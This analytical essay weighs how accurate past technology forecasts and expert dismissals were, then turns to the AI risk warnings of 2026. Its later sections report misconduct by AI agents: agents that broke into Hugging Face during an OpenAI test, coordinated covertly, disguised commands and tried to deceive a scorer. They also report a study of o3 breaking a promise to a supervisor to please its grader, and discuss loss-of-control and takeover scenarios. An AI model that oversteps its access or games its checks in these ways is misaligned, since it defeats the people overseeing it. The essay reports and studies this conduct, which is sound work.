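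Kott and Perconti did confirm Albright's finding that accuracy differed by field. Forecasts about technologies for sensing, communication and command scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and armour. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. This advantage has appeared in three samples with different graders and rules, so lenient scoring is unlikely to explain it.

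### Trends compared with expert opinion

Mullins also compared forecasting methods. The table leaves out two methods that had fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 80 | 48% |
| Describing trends in words | 37 | 41% |
| Computer or mathematical models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

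After Mullins removed a few extreme errors, expert opinion had a success rate of 17%, below the 21% the report gives for an uninformed guess. The report is therefore wrong to conclude that every method, including expert opinion, did better than guessing. The statistical test showed only that expert opinion was not significantly worse than a guess.

The figure for guessing is doubtful too. Mullins assumed that each forecast had a random date and that the event was equally likely to happen in any year of a 59-year span. For a ten-year forecast, an event in any of seven years would count as a success, so the chance of success is 7/59, or 12%. Averaging over forecasts of 1 to 36 years gives 21%. The calculation assumes that every predicted event happens within the span, but many technologies never arrive, so a real guesser would do worse.

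The table also does not show that experts are worse than trend lines at the same task. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a 1964 RAND Corporation report, which included predictions such as "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Half of the numerical trend forecasts came from a United Nations report on the growth of urban and rural populations. Machine intelligence is much harder to predict than population, whatever the method.

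The two studies also differ on what experts do well. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and numerical methods at predicting when. That would suggest that experts judge feasibility well, but the finding was not replicated in the 2018 sample. There, only about a third of the events experts predicted had happened at all, on time or not, compared with two-thirds of those predicted from numerical trends.

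Extending a trend can also produce badly wrong forecasts. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would be gaining more than a year annually. Luu points out that American life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years annually at the time, and that the growth was already slowing. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved his predicted date to 2029.

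### Three novelists and a list of futurists

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they had thought about future technology but were not famous for being right about it. The research firm Arb Research gathered about a third of their non-fiction, extracted every prediction it could find and had contractors grade them. The contractors also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something people already generally knew, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend behind it.

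Karnofsky reports that, among predictions for 30 or more years ahead, Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time. Karnofsky was most impressed by Asimov, whose correct predictions were often detailed and not obvious. Newspapers had celebrated Asimov's 1964 forecasts for 2014 using selected examples, so this fuller count is more informative. Several of Heinlein's correct predictions were easy, such as that nobody would invent time travel. He also made contradictory predictions about whether people would have found a cure for the common cold.

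Luu chose forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found much lower accuracy. Kurzweil was right 7% of the time, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Most of the others had made predictions that were too vague or too distant to score. For comparison, Luu added some forecasters remembered as good, including the software engineer Steve Yegge at 50% and the economist Bryan Caplan at 100%. Luu acknowledges that choosing people from memory could bias the comparison. Caplan's score is also high largely because he mostly bet against other people's bold claims, which made his questions easy.

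Kurzweil's score depends heavily on who grades his predictions. An often-repeated claim puts his accuracy at 86%, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu checked the Wikipedia list cited for that figure and got 7%. Both figures refer to the same list, so differences in the difficulty of the predictions cannot explain the gap. Karnofsky, citing two other assessments of Kurzweil's predictions, calls his record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine".

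Arb's grades are also open to dispute. Heinlein predicted in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years, and Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961. A reader of Karnofsky's essay noticed that Arb had marked the prediction as incorrect, which makes sense only if Heinlein meant travel for ordinary passengers.

### Whether the record can support a conclusion

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for better evidence and concluded that it is difficult to learn much from past long-range forecasts. Many are too vague to score. For example, RAND's 1964 report predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but did not specify how accurate they had to be. Others are clear but hard to check, such as a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000.

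Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can measure their calibration. Few studies have a baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time, to show how hard the questions were. Most forecasters had little reason to expect anyone to check their forecasts. Since nobody assigned forecasting methods at random, a method may seem accurate because its users chose easier subjects.

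Muehlhauser commissioned the 2018 study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, but warned readers against drawing major conclusions from it. One problem is that it treats every forecast as a claim about when something will first happen. For example, RAND predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984. The bazooka had existed since 1942, so the database appears to record the forecast as an error of 42 years.

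Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, accepts that nobody has a good baseline but thinks people can still learn something from the predictions. He suggests reading them, judging how hard they were and checking whether the forecaster did better than someone guessing blindly. He can also accept weaker evidence than Muehlhauser can, because he only wants to know whether forecasts about advanced AI deserve attention. A record like Asimov's is enough to justify paying attention to such forecasts, but not to justify relying on a particular date.

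Muehlhauser's objections apply most strongly to rankings of forecasting methods, because the choice of documents could explain the whole result, and less to the greater accuracy of computing forecasts, which appeared in three separate samples. He considers the best available work to be that of Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified superforecasters. Tetlock asked precise questions and recorded probabilities, but his questions were mostly about politics and economics. In 2023 he and his colleagues reported that, in forecasts of up to 25 years, specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders.

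### Dismissals and first demonstrations

The samples contain very few predictions that a technology would not arrive. Mullins notes that the 2018 data include no forecasts that something will not happen before a certain time. Kott and Perconti's 81 statements include at least two negative predictions, that laser weapons and electromagnetic guns would not be available on vehicles or aircraft. A sample of things that people expected to happen cannot show how often they were right when they confidently ruled something out. Kott and Perconti also did not count technologies that nobody had predicted, which they regard as a serious gap.

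In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions made by Americans in that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions of change and predictions that things would stay the same did not differ significantly in accuracy. Technical expertise improved accuracy slightly at best, and expertise in the particular subject did not improve it. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which is a reason to be more careful with claims about hazards than with claims about feasibility.

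Wise's result does not support Clarke's law that eminent scientists are usually wrong when they call something impossible. It does not refute the law either, because someone can think a change is possible but not expect it for reasons of cost or demand. *Futurism's Track Record*, an online essay based on reading many old predictions, comes closer to Clarke's view, arguing that educated opinion has nearly always underestimated what would become feasible, while futurists have judged feasibility better but expected things too soon. These are impressions, though, and a reader who remembers the successful technologies will naturally find that people underestimated them.

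It is less clear from the scored samples whether forecasters expect things too soon. Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found that predicted dates were too early about as often as too late. But a forecast's error in years can't be calculated unless the event has happened, and only 236 of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's statistical analysis had a date of occurrence to compare with the prediction. For the 19 expert predictions among those 236, the events happened six years earlier than predicted on average, which makes the experts look too cautious. Another 39 expert predictions had no date of occurrence, and most of those were probably too optimistic.

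Most of these forecasts also concern how far something that already existed would grow or improve, and more than two-thirds of Mullins's sample was not about technology. Even the newer statistical work that Lafond reviews in *Forecasting Technological Progress* uses curves of past performance, which a technology does not have before its first demonstration. Scoring feasibility judgments would require a collection of statements about technologies that did not yet work, including every dismissal, with separate grades for whether each technology arrived and when. None of these studies provides that, so they do not show how often experts are right when they dismiss a technology.

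## Which signals separated good judgments from bad ones

The error rate of expert dismissals is unknown, so readers have to judge each new one by its argument and by the person making it. The documented cases suggest several signals, such as whether the dismissal includes a measured quantity, states a condition or comes from someone famous.

### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is how much more often a signal appears when a claim is true than when it is false. If a signal appears in four of five true claims and two of five false ones, its ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2. Multiplying a claim's starting odds by the ratio gives its new odds. A claim with a 10% chance of being true has odds of 1 to 9. The signal raises them to 2 to 9, a probability of 2/11, or about 18%. The claim is still probably false, even though most true claims have the signal. A signal would need a ratio of 9 to raise the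 probability from 10% to 50%.

The table shows which of five signals applied to each of ten judgments. An existence proof counts only if it supported the judgment. A measured gap compares a measured quantity with the value the technology needs. The last signal is whether the expert did research in the field that decided the question. Fleischmann and Pons get a "no" because they were chemists making a claim about nuclear physics.

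| Judgment | Existence proof | Measured gap | Judged in parts | Condition stated | Researcher in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right** | | | | | |
| Chanute, 1894: people can fly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rutherford, 1933–36: no power from known reactions | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Landau, 1934: neutrons might release the energy | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Levy, 1968: no program will beat him in ten years | No | No | No | No | No |
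| Physicists, 1989: palladium cells do not produce fusion power | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Wrong** | | | | | |
| Newcomb, 1901: flight needs a new metal or force | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Bohr, 1939: nobody can separate enough uranium-235 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer chess champion by 1967 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| McGrath and Solter, 1984: mammals cannot be cloned | No | No | No | No | Yes |
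| Fleischmann and Pons, 1989: palladium cells produce fusion power | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Right to wrong** | 1 to 1 | 3 to 0 | 2 to 1 | 4 to 2 | 4 to 3 |
| **Likelihood ratio** | 1 | Undefined | 2 | 2 | 1.3 |

### Signals in the argument

An expert who calls something impossible may mean that a law of nature forbids it or only that an ingredient is missing. *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints much of a chapter from Clarke's 1962 book *Profiles of the Future* in which he made a similar distinction. He accused Newcomb of a "failure of nerve" because the facts needed for flight were already in print, and Rutherford of the more forgivable "failure of imagination" because the vital fact was still undiscovered. His other example was the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never learn what the stars are made of. The spectroscope, which identifies elements by their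 light, proved Comte wrong within a generation.

A claim of impossibility deserves the most trust when it rests on a law that applies to every known route to the result. Experts can mistake a missing piece of knowledge or technique for such a law, as McGrath and Solter did with cloning and Oppenheimer did for a few hours with fission. Both had shown only that one route would not work. The case against cold fusion was stronger because it applied to every palladium cell.

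The advance that experts say is needed may also differ from the one that makes a technology work. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer in the nineteenth century but never completed it, and Clarke blamed the poor precision engineering of the day. After Babbage's death, a biographer concluded that the machine would "doubtless" remain a theoretical possibility forever. Computers came in the 1940s from electronics rather than better gears, much as flight came without the metal Newcomb had thought it needed.

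Existence proofs helped most with claims about what nature allows. Birds were evidence that flight was possible, the Sun was evidence that fusion was, and newts that regrow legs gave biologists a reason to keep an open mind about cloning. But nobody in 1934 knew of a natural nuclear chain reaction, and that didn't show that one was impossible. Human champions proved that master-level chess was possible, but Simon and Newell's forecast for computer chess was still thirty years too early. Muons cause fusion in cold hydrogen, but by a different process from the one Fleischmann and Pons claimed, so muon fusion did not support their claim.

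Of the signals in the table, a measured gap best separated good judgments from bad ones. Rutherford knew how many protons hit their target, Chanute knew what engines weighed, and the critics of cold fusion knew how many neutrons to expect. The signal also worked for Fermi's multiplication factor and the ratings of chess programs. It partly failed for fusion power, where physicists have known the threshold since 1955 and have measured their distance from it but still missed their predicted dates.

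Measuring also doesn't help if the threshold is for the wrong design. Ord recounts that in May 1939 Francis Perrin, a colleague of Joliot-Curie, published a critical mass estimate of 44 tons, or 13 tons with a neutron reflector. Nine months later Frisch and Peierls estimated about a pound for a different design. Nobody could have predicted that drop by extrapolating from earlier estimates.

Splitting a problem into parts shows whether a technology needs all of them or any one of them. Assuming the chances are independent, a technology that needs three parts, each with an 80% chance of working, has a 51% chance of success (0.8³). On the same assumption, a technology that needs any one of three routes to work, each with a 40% chance, has a 78% chance of success (1 − 0.6³). Ord has diagrammed the atomic bomb in this way. The bomb needed fission, a chain reaction and a major political commitment,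 but either uranium-235 or plutonium would do, and there were several ways to separate uranium-235.

Bohr broke the problem into parts too, and he was right that pure uranium-235 might explode. But he assumed that any bomb would require separating uranium isotopes, and plutonium, which nobody had yet made, could be used instead. Breaking a problem into parts can therefore lead to a judgment that is too pessimistic if it omits a route nobody has thought of, or too optimistic if it omits an obstacle.

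Stating a condition that would change the judgment is a sign of careful thought, but the condition can be wrong, as Newcomb's was. Stating one is useful mainly because other people can check it. Once Landau had stated his, anyone who heard about fission knew what to measure. Levy stated no condition in 1968 and won his bet, but nobody could tell from the bet in advance when his judgment would stop being true.

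### Signals in the people

Experts who worked closely on a technology were more reliable about what known methods could do than about what would come next. Rutherford, Bohr, and McGrath and Solter all led the relevant research and still misjudged later developments. Szilard was right about the chain reaction before he had worked in nuclear physics, but other outsiders were badly wrong, including Newcomb and also Campbell, who estimated that a Moon rocket would have to weigh a million tons.

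The scientists closest to recombinant DNA raised a false alarm about it. Experts disagree about whether those scientists should have known better at the time, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published Grace's study of Asilomar.

A lack of expert consensus is no reason to think that a technology is far off. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, found that experts usually disagreed about which methods would work until one did. Few of the researchers competing to build a laser expected the successful design to work. Disputes about penicillin's properties were a major cause of its ten-year delay, and some Manhattan Project scientists expected the bomb to fail entirely.

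Disagreement among experts is no reason to think that an advance is near. Korzekwa looked only at technologies that succeeded, so the essay can show how common disagreement is before a success, but not how common it is when no success is near. Experts have also disagreed about fusion power for decades. Korzekwa acknowledges that the sample favoured advances with clear measures of progress, and gives about a 50% chance that at least one of the essay's four patterns is mostly wrong.

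Expert agreement on a measurable prediction is a much stronger signal than agreement on why experiments failed. Physicists who rejected cold fusion agreed on how many neutrons it should emit, whereas biologists who thought specialized cells could not form a whole animal agreed on an explanation for failed experiments.

When people reach the same idea independently, that is some evidence that the idea follows from what they know. Szilard and Landau each thought of a neutron chain reaction before fission was discovered. Ord writes that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer all saw the possibility within about a week of the news of fission. But people can also make the same mistake independently. Groups in Rome, Berlin and Paris all mistook the products of fission for new heavy elements because they shared an assumption about how much a nucleus could change.

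Incentives explain some errors, but they can't be used to identify those errors in advance. Fusion planners needed money and named dates that were too early, but Goddard also needed money for his rockets, and he was right. Willingness to bet money didn't separate good judges from bad ones either, since Levy and McCarthy bet on opposite sides of the same question.

People worth listening to usually revised their views quickly. Oppenheimer changed his mind about fission as soon as he saw the pulses, Fermi changed course within weeks, and the Georgia Tech group within days withdrew its claim to have detected neutrons. By contrast, Newcomb dropped his qualifications after the Wrights had flown, and Fleischmann and Pons defended their claim by proposing an unknown process. But a reader can use this signal only after new evidence arrives, and someone who revises quickly can be wrong until then.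 Revision can also make a forecast worse, as it did when Hyatt learned more about his chess program's weaknesses.

### Clarke's law

In his first law, Clarke used eminence as the signal, trusting a distinguished elderly scientist who says something is possible but not one who says it is impossible. He modeled the law on Rutherford, and argued from Rutherford's example that the acknowledged master of a field is not the best guide to its future, because too much knowledge can "clog the wheels of imagination".

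Clarke wrongly claimed that Rutherford had not considered whether a nuclear reaction might release more energy than it takes to start. Rutherford said publicly that the lithium reaction did this. He did not know of a reaction that would set off the next one, but neither did anyone else, so his age does not explain this gap in his knowledge.

Clarke, partly joking, defined "elderly" as over thirty in physics, mathematics and astronautics, which makes his law hard to use. Szilard was 35 when he thought of the chain reaction, and Frisch and Peierls were 35 and 32 when they wrote their memorandum. Nearly everyone with enough experience to have an opinion counts as elderly, so age cannot distinguish the people who were right from those who were wrong.

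Cold fusion contradicts both halves of Clarke's law. Fleischmann, a distinguished electrochemist, was 61 when he wrongly claimed that his cells produced fusion. Koonin was one of the physicists who showed how implausible this was. He was right, and at 37 he was also elderly by Clarke's definition. The law is no help when distinguished scientists disagree, which is when a reader most needs it.

Clarke was wrong too, when he argued for cold fusion to the editors of Scientific American in 1999. Collins, in *Remembering Sir Arthur C. Clarke, 1917-2008*, thinks he may even have quoted his own law to them.

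Isaac Asimov had already proposed an exception in a 1977 corollary, quoted in SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws*. It says that when the public rallies with great fervour around an idea that elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are "then, after all, probably right". This would give the right answer for cold fusion if its supporters count as the public. But space travel also had passionate amateur supporters in the 1950s, so applying the corollary might have wrongly supported Woolley's view that it was "utter bilge".

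The half of the law about possibility holds up better, partly because a scientist who calls something possible sets no deadline and can still be right if it takes a century. How well the half about impossibility holds up depends on which claims are counted, since scientists who reject perpetual-motion machines are right every time.

### When experts can develop skill

Psychologists have studied expert judgment in fields where people make the same kind of decision many times. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career finding errors in intuition, and Gary Klein had spent his admiring the intuition of firefighters and nurses. They expected to disagree, but found that they mostly did not. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), name two conditions for skilled intuition:

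- The environment must be regular enough that cues available now are reliably connected to what happens later.
- The expert must have had long practice in that environment, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in judgment emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify. A fire commander who senses that a floor is about to give way has seen many fires and soon learns whether each judgment was right, while someone who forecasts politics decades ahead has neither advantage. People without both advantages still have strong intuitions, but their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy because it depends more on the consistency of their information than on its quality.

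First demonstrations of a technology meet neither condition. Each happens only once, often decades after the forecast, and through a discovery that may resemble no earlier one, so scientists cannot practise predicting an event like the first reactor. A scientist's feeling that a technology is imminent or centuries away therefore deserves little weight, even when the feeling is strong and the scientist is good.

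A scientist may be very reliable on only part of the question. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. Weather forecasters, for instance, do better with rain and temperature than with hail. Kahneman and Klein also cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that lists physicists and astronomers among the professions with real skill, and intelligence analysts and stockbrokers among those without it. Newcomb was an astronomer and Rutherford a physicist, but the review covered the everyday work of these professions, not predictions about inventions.

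The British MAUD report of 1941 was more accurate on questions within its physicists' expertise than on those outside it. According to Ord's comparison, they expected a bomb to need 10 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth or a sixth of what the first uranium bomb contained, and to explode with about a quarter of that bomb's force. They also expected a plant making ten bombs a year to cost $20 million, and the American plants cost more than 40 times as much. The physicists could test a cross section in the laboratory within months, but they had never built a factory for separating isotopes.

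This is a reason, independent of the ten judgments in the table, to trust measured gaps. Measurement is the part of a feasibility judgment on which experts get quick, clear feedback.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients would get typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and he gave them the disease because he did not wash his hands. Dismissing a technology can similarly make the prediction come true if funders believe it. British support for AI fell after Lighthill's report, so slow progress in Britain over the next decade was poor evidence that he had been right.

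### How much ten judgments can show

The ratio of 2 for a stated condition depends on debatable choices. Bohr said that a bomb would take the entire efforts of a country, and someone could fairly count that as right. The signal would then appear in five of six right judgments and one of four wrong ones, a ratio of 3.3. If the critics of cold fusion had not said what would change their minds, the original ratio would fall to 1.5. Depending on these choices, a starting probability of 10% would rise to between 14% and 27%.

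Chance could also have produced the pattern. Six of the ten judgments stated a condition. If stating a condition had nothing to do with being right, four or more of those six would still be among the five right judgments 26% of the time. If five signals were independent of each other and of being right, and each had that 26% chance, at least one would look this good 78% of the time. All three judgments with the measured-gap signal were right, but that would happen by chance one time in twelve. The ratio for that signal is undefined because none of the wrong judgments had it. If one had, the ratio would be 3.

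The larger problem is that the signals came from the cases used to test them. Anyone who knows that Landau was right and Newcomb was wrong will look for a difference in what they did and find one. Clarke's law has the same weakness, since he derived it from the mistakes it explains. The ten judgments are also famous, and whoever fills in the table knows how each turned out.

Readers also can't multiply the ratios together, because the signals aren't independent. An expert who has measured a gap can easily say what measurement would close it, so these signals tend to occur together and partly repeat the same information. If they were independent, two signals with a ratio of 2 each would raise a probability of 10% to 31%.

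A fair test would start with a full list of old judgments, including forgotten ones, and choose the signals in advance. People who did not know the outcomes would then look for those signals. If a stated condition really appears in 80% of right judgments and 40% of wrong ones, a study would need about 45 judgments, half of them wrong, to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

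In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that any signal will alert people in time. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in forms. Students reported the smoke 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to leave, since everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

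He argues that no such alarm will precede artificial general intelligence, for these reasons:

- Major technologies often seem decades away a few years before they arrive, even to the people who build them. His examples are Wilbur Wright in 1901 and Fermi in 1939.
- The date depends on the best knowledge anywhere, and most experts judge by their own.
- Researchers judge difficulty by today's tools, but the breakthrough will come with better ones.
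- Any sign short of the thing itself is open to argument. When a computer wins at chess, people may conclude that chess was easier than they thought.

Yudkowsky's historical evidence is weaker than he makes it sound. Wilbur Wright's remark comes from a recollection seven years later, and Yudkowsky is among the writers who turn Fermi's rough 10% into 90% confidence that a chain reaction was impossible. He adds that Fermi later put nuclear power fifty years off, but admits he has no citation for this.

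The choice of examples matters more. Simon, Bhabha and the planners of fusion reactors were also insiders, and they expected success too soon. Nearly two decades before Deep Blue's victory, chess ratings were used to predict its date to within five years. Go supports Yudkowsky, because success came in two years when the leading programmer had expected it to take about ten.

Being surprised by a breakthrough is not a sign of bad forecasting. A reader of the essay pointed out that someone rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. Similarly, if a technology has a 2% chance of arriving each year, the average wait is fifty years. Out of 100 such technologies, about four would arrive within two years of a sensible forecast of fifty years, and people would write about those four.

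Yudkowsky also describes asking a panel of leading AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence he got two answers, emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything and scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test the ability to work out what a pronoun refers to. He takes the silence as evidence that the panel had no real model behind its confidence about the distant future. That criticism is fair, but researchers could make sound short-term predictions about what AI could not do when asked for specific ones. Both answers seem to have held for the two years, though programs passed 80% on the schemas in 2019.

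Korzekwa found that lesser-known advances usually came before breakthroughs, as the intense flash lamps of the 1930s and 1940s did before the laser. But progress of every kind was speeding up in the centuries when these breakthroughs occurred, so such advances may not help much in predicting which breakthrough is next. Korzekwa also found that first versions are nearly always poor. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a short message and failed after three weeks. Because first versions are so limited, people usually have some time to react after a first demonstration, but the atomic bomb was an exception.

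MIRI's *New report*, a summary of Grace's study of Szilard, points out that some governments acted on the neutron counts of 1939 while others saw little urgency in them. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that no sign convinces everyone, and counts against the idea that nobody can recognize one.

Grace (2021) replies that people seldom wait for an alarm. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people with unconcerned companions stayed seated even while a real fire alarm rang. Groups more often act as evidence builds and a few people risk looking foolish, as happened with recombinant DNA. A 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences led to bans on gases that damage the ozone layer, but only because some scientists had been worried enough to investigate. Grace agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to respond, and suggests correcting for it instead of assuming that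 no evidence will be clear enough.

On this view, warning signs vary in strength, depending on how often they turn out to be false alarms. *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios*, a web essay that recommends Grace's reply, gives a 20% chance that multibillion-dollar investments in brand-new AI companies will be a valid alarm and a 15% chance that they will be a false one. Such an alarm would be right about 57% of the time. These figures are guesses, offered without a defense, but they could be checked, unlike a claim that something simply is or is not a warning sign.

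## Weighing the AI warnings of 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) sets his statement beside others from researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Two days later Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

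Warnings like these combine several claims, and people who accept some of them reject others:

- AI will become better than people at most intellectual work.
- It will do so soon.
- AI will speed up its own development.
- People may lose control of it.
- It will help some people to cause harm on a huge scale.

### Whether AI will surpass people, and when

Even many sceptics accept that AI will surpass people eventually. In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The eleven worried participants, all specialists, gave 88%. The human brain shows that a physical system can do intellectual work, which supports both forecasts.

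Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, makes a narrower, known-means objection. He argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence by getting bigger, because they learn mainly from text and have no adequate model of the physical world. The slow progress of household robots fits his argument, but AI's recent mathematical proofs show that the method can go much further in abstract work than many experts expected.

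The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mainly dispute the speed of AI's effects. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to reorganize their work around it are separate steps, and that the later steps take decades. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote two months later that "the takeoff has started". Both views could be right if laboratories advance quickly while hospitals and factories change slowly.

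The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts contributed to, found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026, METR estimated that length at 3.1 hours for 80% reliability. Reaching a month of working time, about 167 hours, would take 5.75 more doublings. That would take 40 months at the old rate, until September 2029, but only 23 months if each doubling takes four months. The trend supports an early date for long programming tasks, but it is weaker evidence about work that can't be graded automatically.

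### AI that speeds up AI research

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier (2026), a statement that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories see a real risk that AI will then improve too fast for people to understand or control it.

AI has already contributed to its own development. In 2025 DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had found a faster way to do some of the calculations used to train the company's Gemini models, which cut training time by 1%. Altman called such contributions a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". The important question is how much of the research AI can speed up. If AI does a share *a* of the work *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then

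overall speed = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If AI does half the work of research a hundred times as fast, research goes only about twice as fast, and if it does 90% of the work, about nine times as fast. The work that AI doesn't speed up might include experiments that need scarce computer chips and decisions about which results to believe.

Evidence about how much AI research models can do is mixed. By the end of 2025, models had outperformed human experts on a set of short AI research problems, but a year later none met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff on real research tasks. According to Bengio's report, progress by 2030 could plausibly slow, continue or accelerate dramatically. Experts have therefore measured parts of the process, but they have not agreed on the point at which humans would lose control of it.

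### What losing control would take

Bengio's report defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control, where regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. This would require AI that can undermine control, tends to do so, and has access to systems that give it the opportunity. Researchers had seen early versions of some of these abilities in laboratory tests. Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that a number of concerns "were only theoretical until this year".

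The report nevertheless concluded in February 2026 that existing systems could not cause a loss of control. Agents lost track of long tasks, could not adapt to many obstacles and could not reliably copy themselves to new computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of AI by ordinary means, such as limiting its permissions and monitoring it, even if its goals are imperfect. LeCun proposes building systems that can act only on goals people give them, within fixed safety limits. Hinton, who is less confident, told CBS News in April 2025 that there was a 10 to 20% chance of AI taking control from people.

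### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, some AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software flaws. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

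Mistakes in the test made many of these agents' tasks impossible. The agents found a way to produce the required answers, but in their written reasoning they wrongly assumed that the automated scorer would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group. Agents disguised commands in about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined.

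Bengio's report had said five months earlier that agents lacked the capacity for sustained independent operation, and this incident shows that the judgment needs revising. Hundreds of agents had worked together for days, on a project nobody gave them. It was still not a loss of control as the report defines it. The agents lost their access to Hugging Face by 13 July, and METR saw them trying to deceive the scorer, not people. (Agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems after that date.)

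Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a much stronger conclusion. She wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with known cheating six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expected that within six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company. A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks and that communicating and hiding information had become useful for this.

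The simpler explanation fits most of METR's findings, but it is only partly reassuring, because agents could do serious damage without wanting power. Cotra's "50%" is an impression, since nobody knows how far there is to go. Her six-month forecast, which runs to the end of February 2027, is more useful because people can test for the capability. METR did not investigate the questions that matter most for judging the risk of catastrophe: whether the agents would have done anything worse, whether their behavior was part of a wider pattern, and how training had produced it.

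Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually cause a catastrophe through loss of control. They also think an incident like this had an 80% chance of happening by now if such a catastrophe is coming, and a 40% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 2, so their estimate rises to about 9.5%. It would hardly rise if they thought any careless company would have had such an incident. A reader of Cotra's essay asked why OpenAI had not run the tests on computers with no internet connection. If precautions that simple would have prevented the attack, the attack is evidence of poor safeguards at one company as well as of dangerous AI.

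### Models that learn to please the grader

Developers train AI models partly by having an automated grader score the models' work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn to do what the developers want or whatever the grader rewards. The two are hard to tell apart because they usually lead to the same behavior.

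The team separated them by training two copies of a model on invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The model then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a programming task. This is how often versions of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise:

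| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing | Documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader. It already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents about an honest grader made it more honest, and the others changed little.

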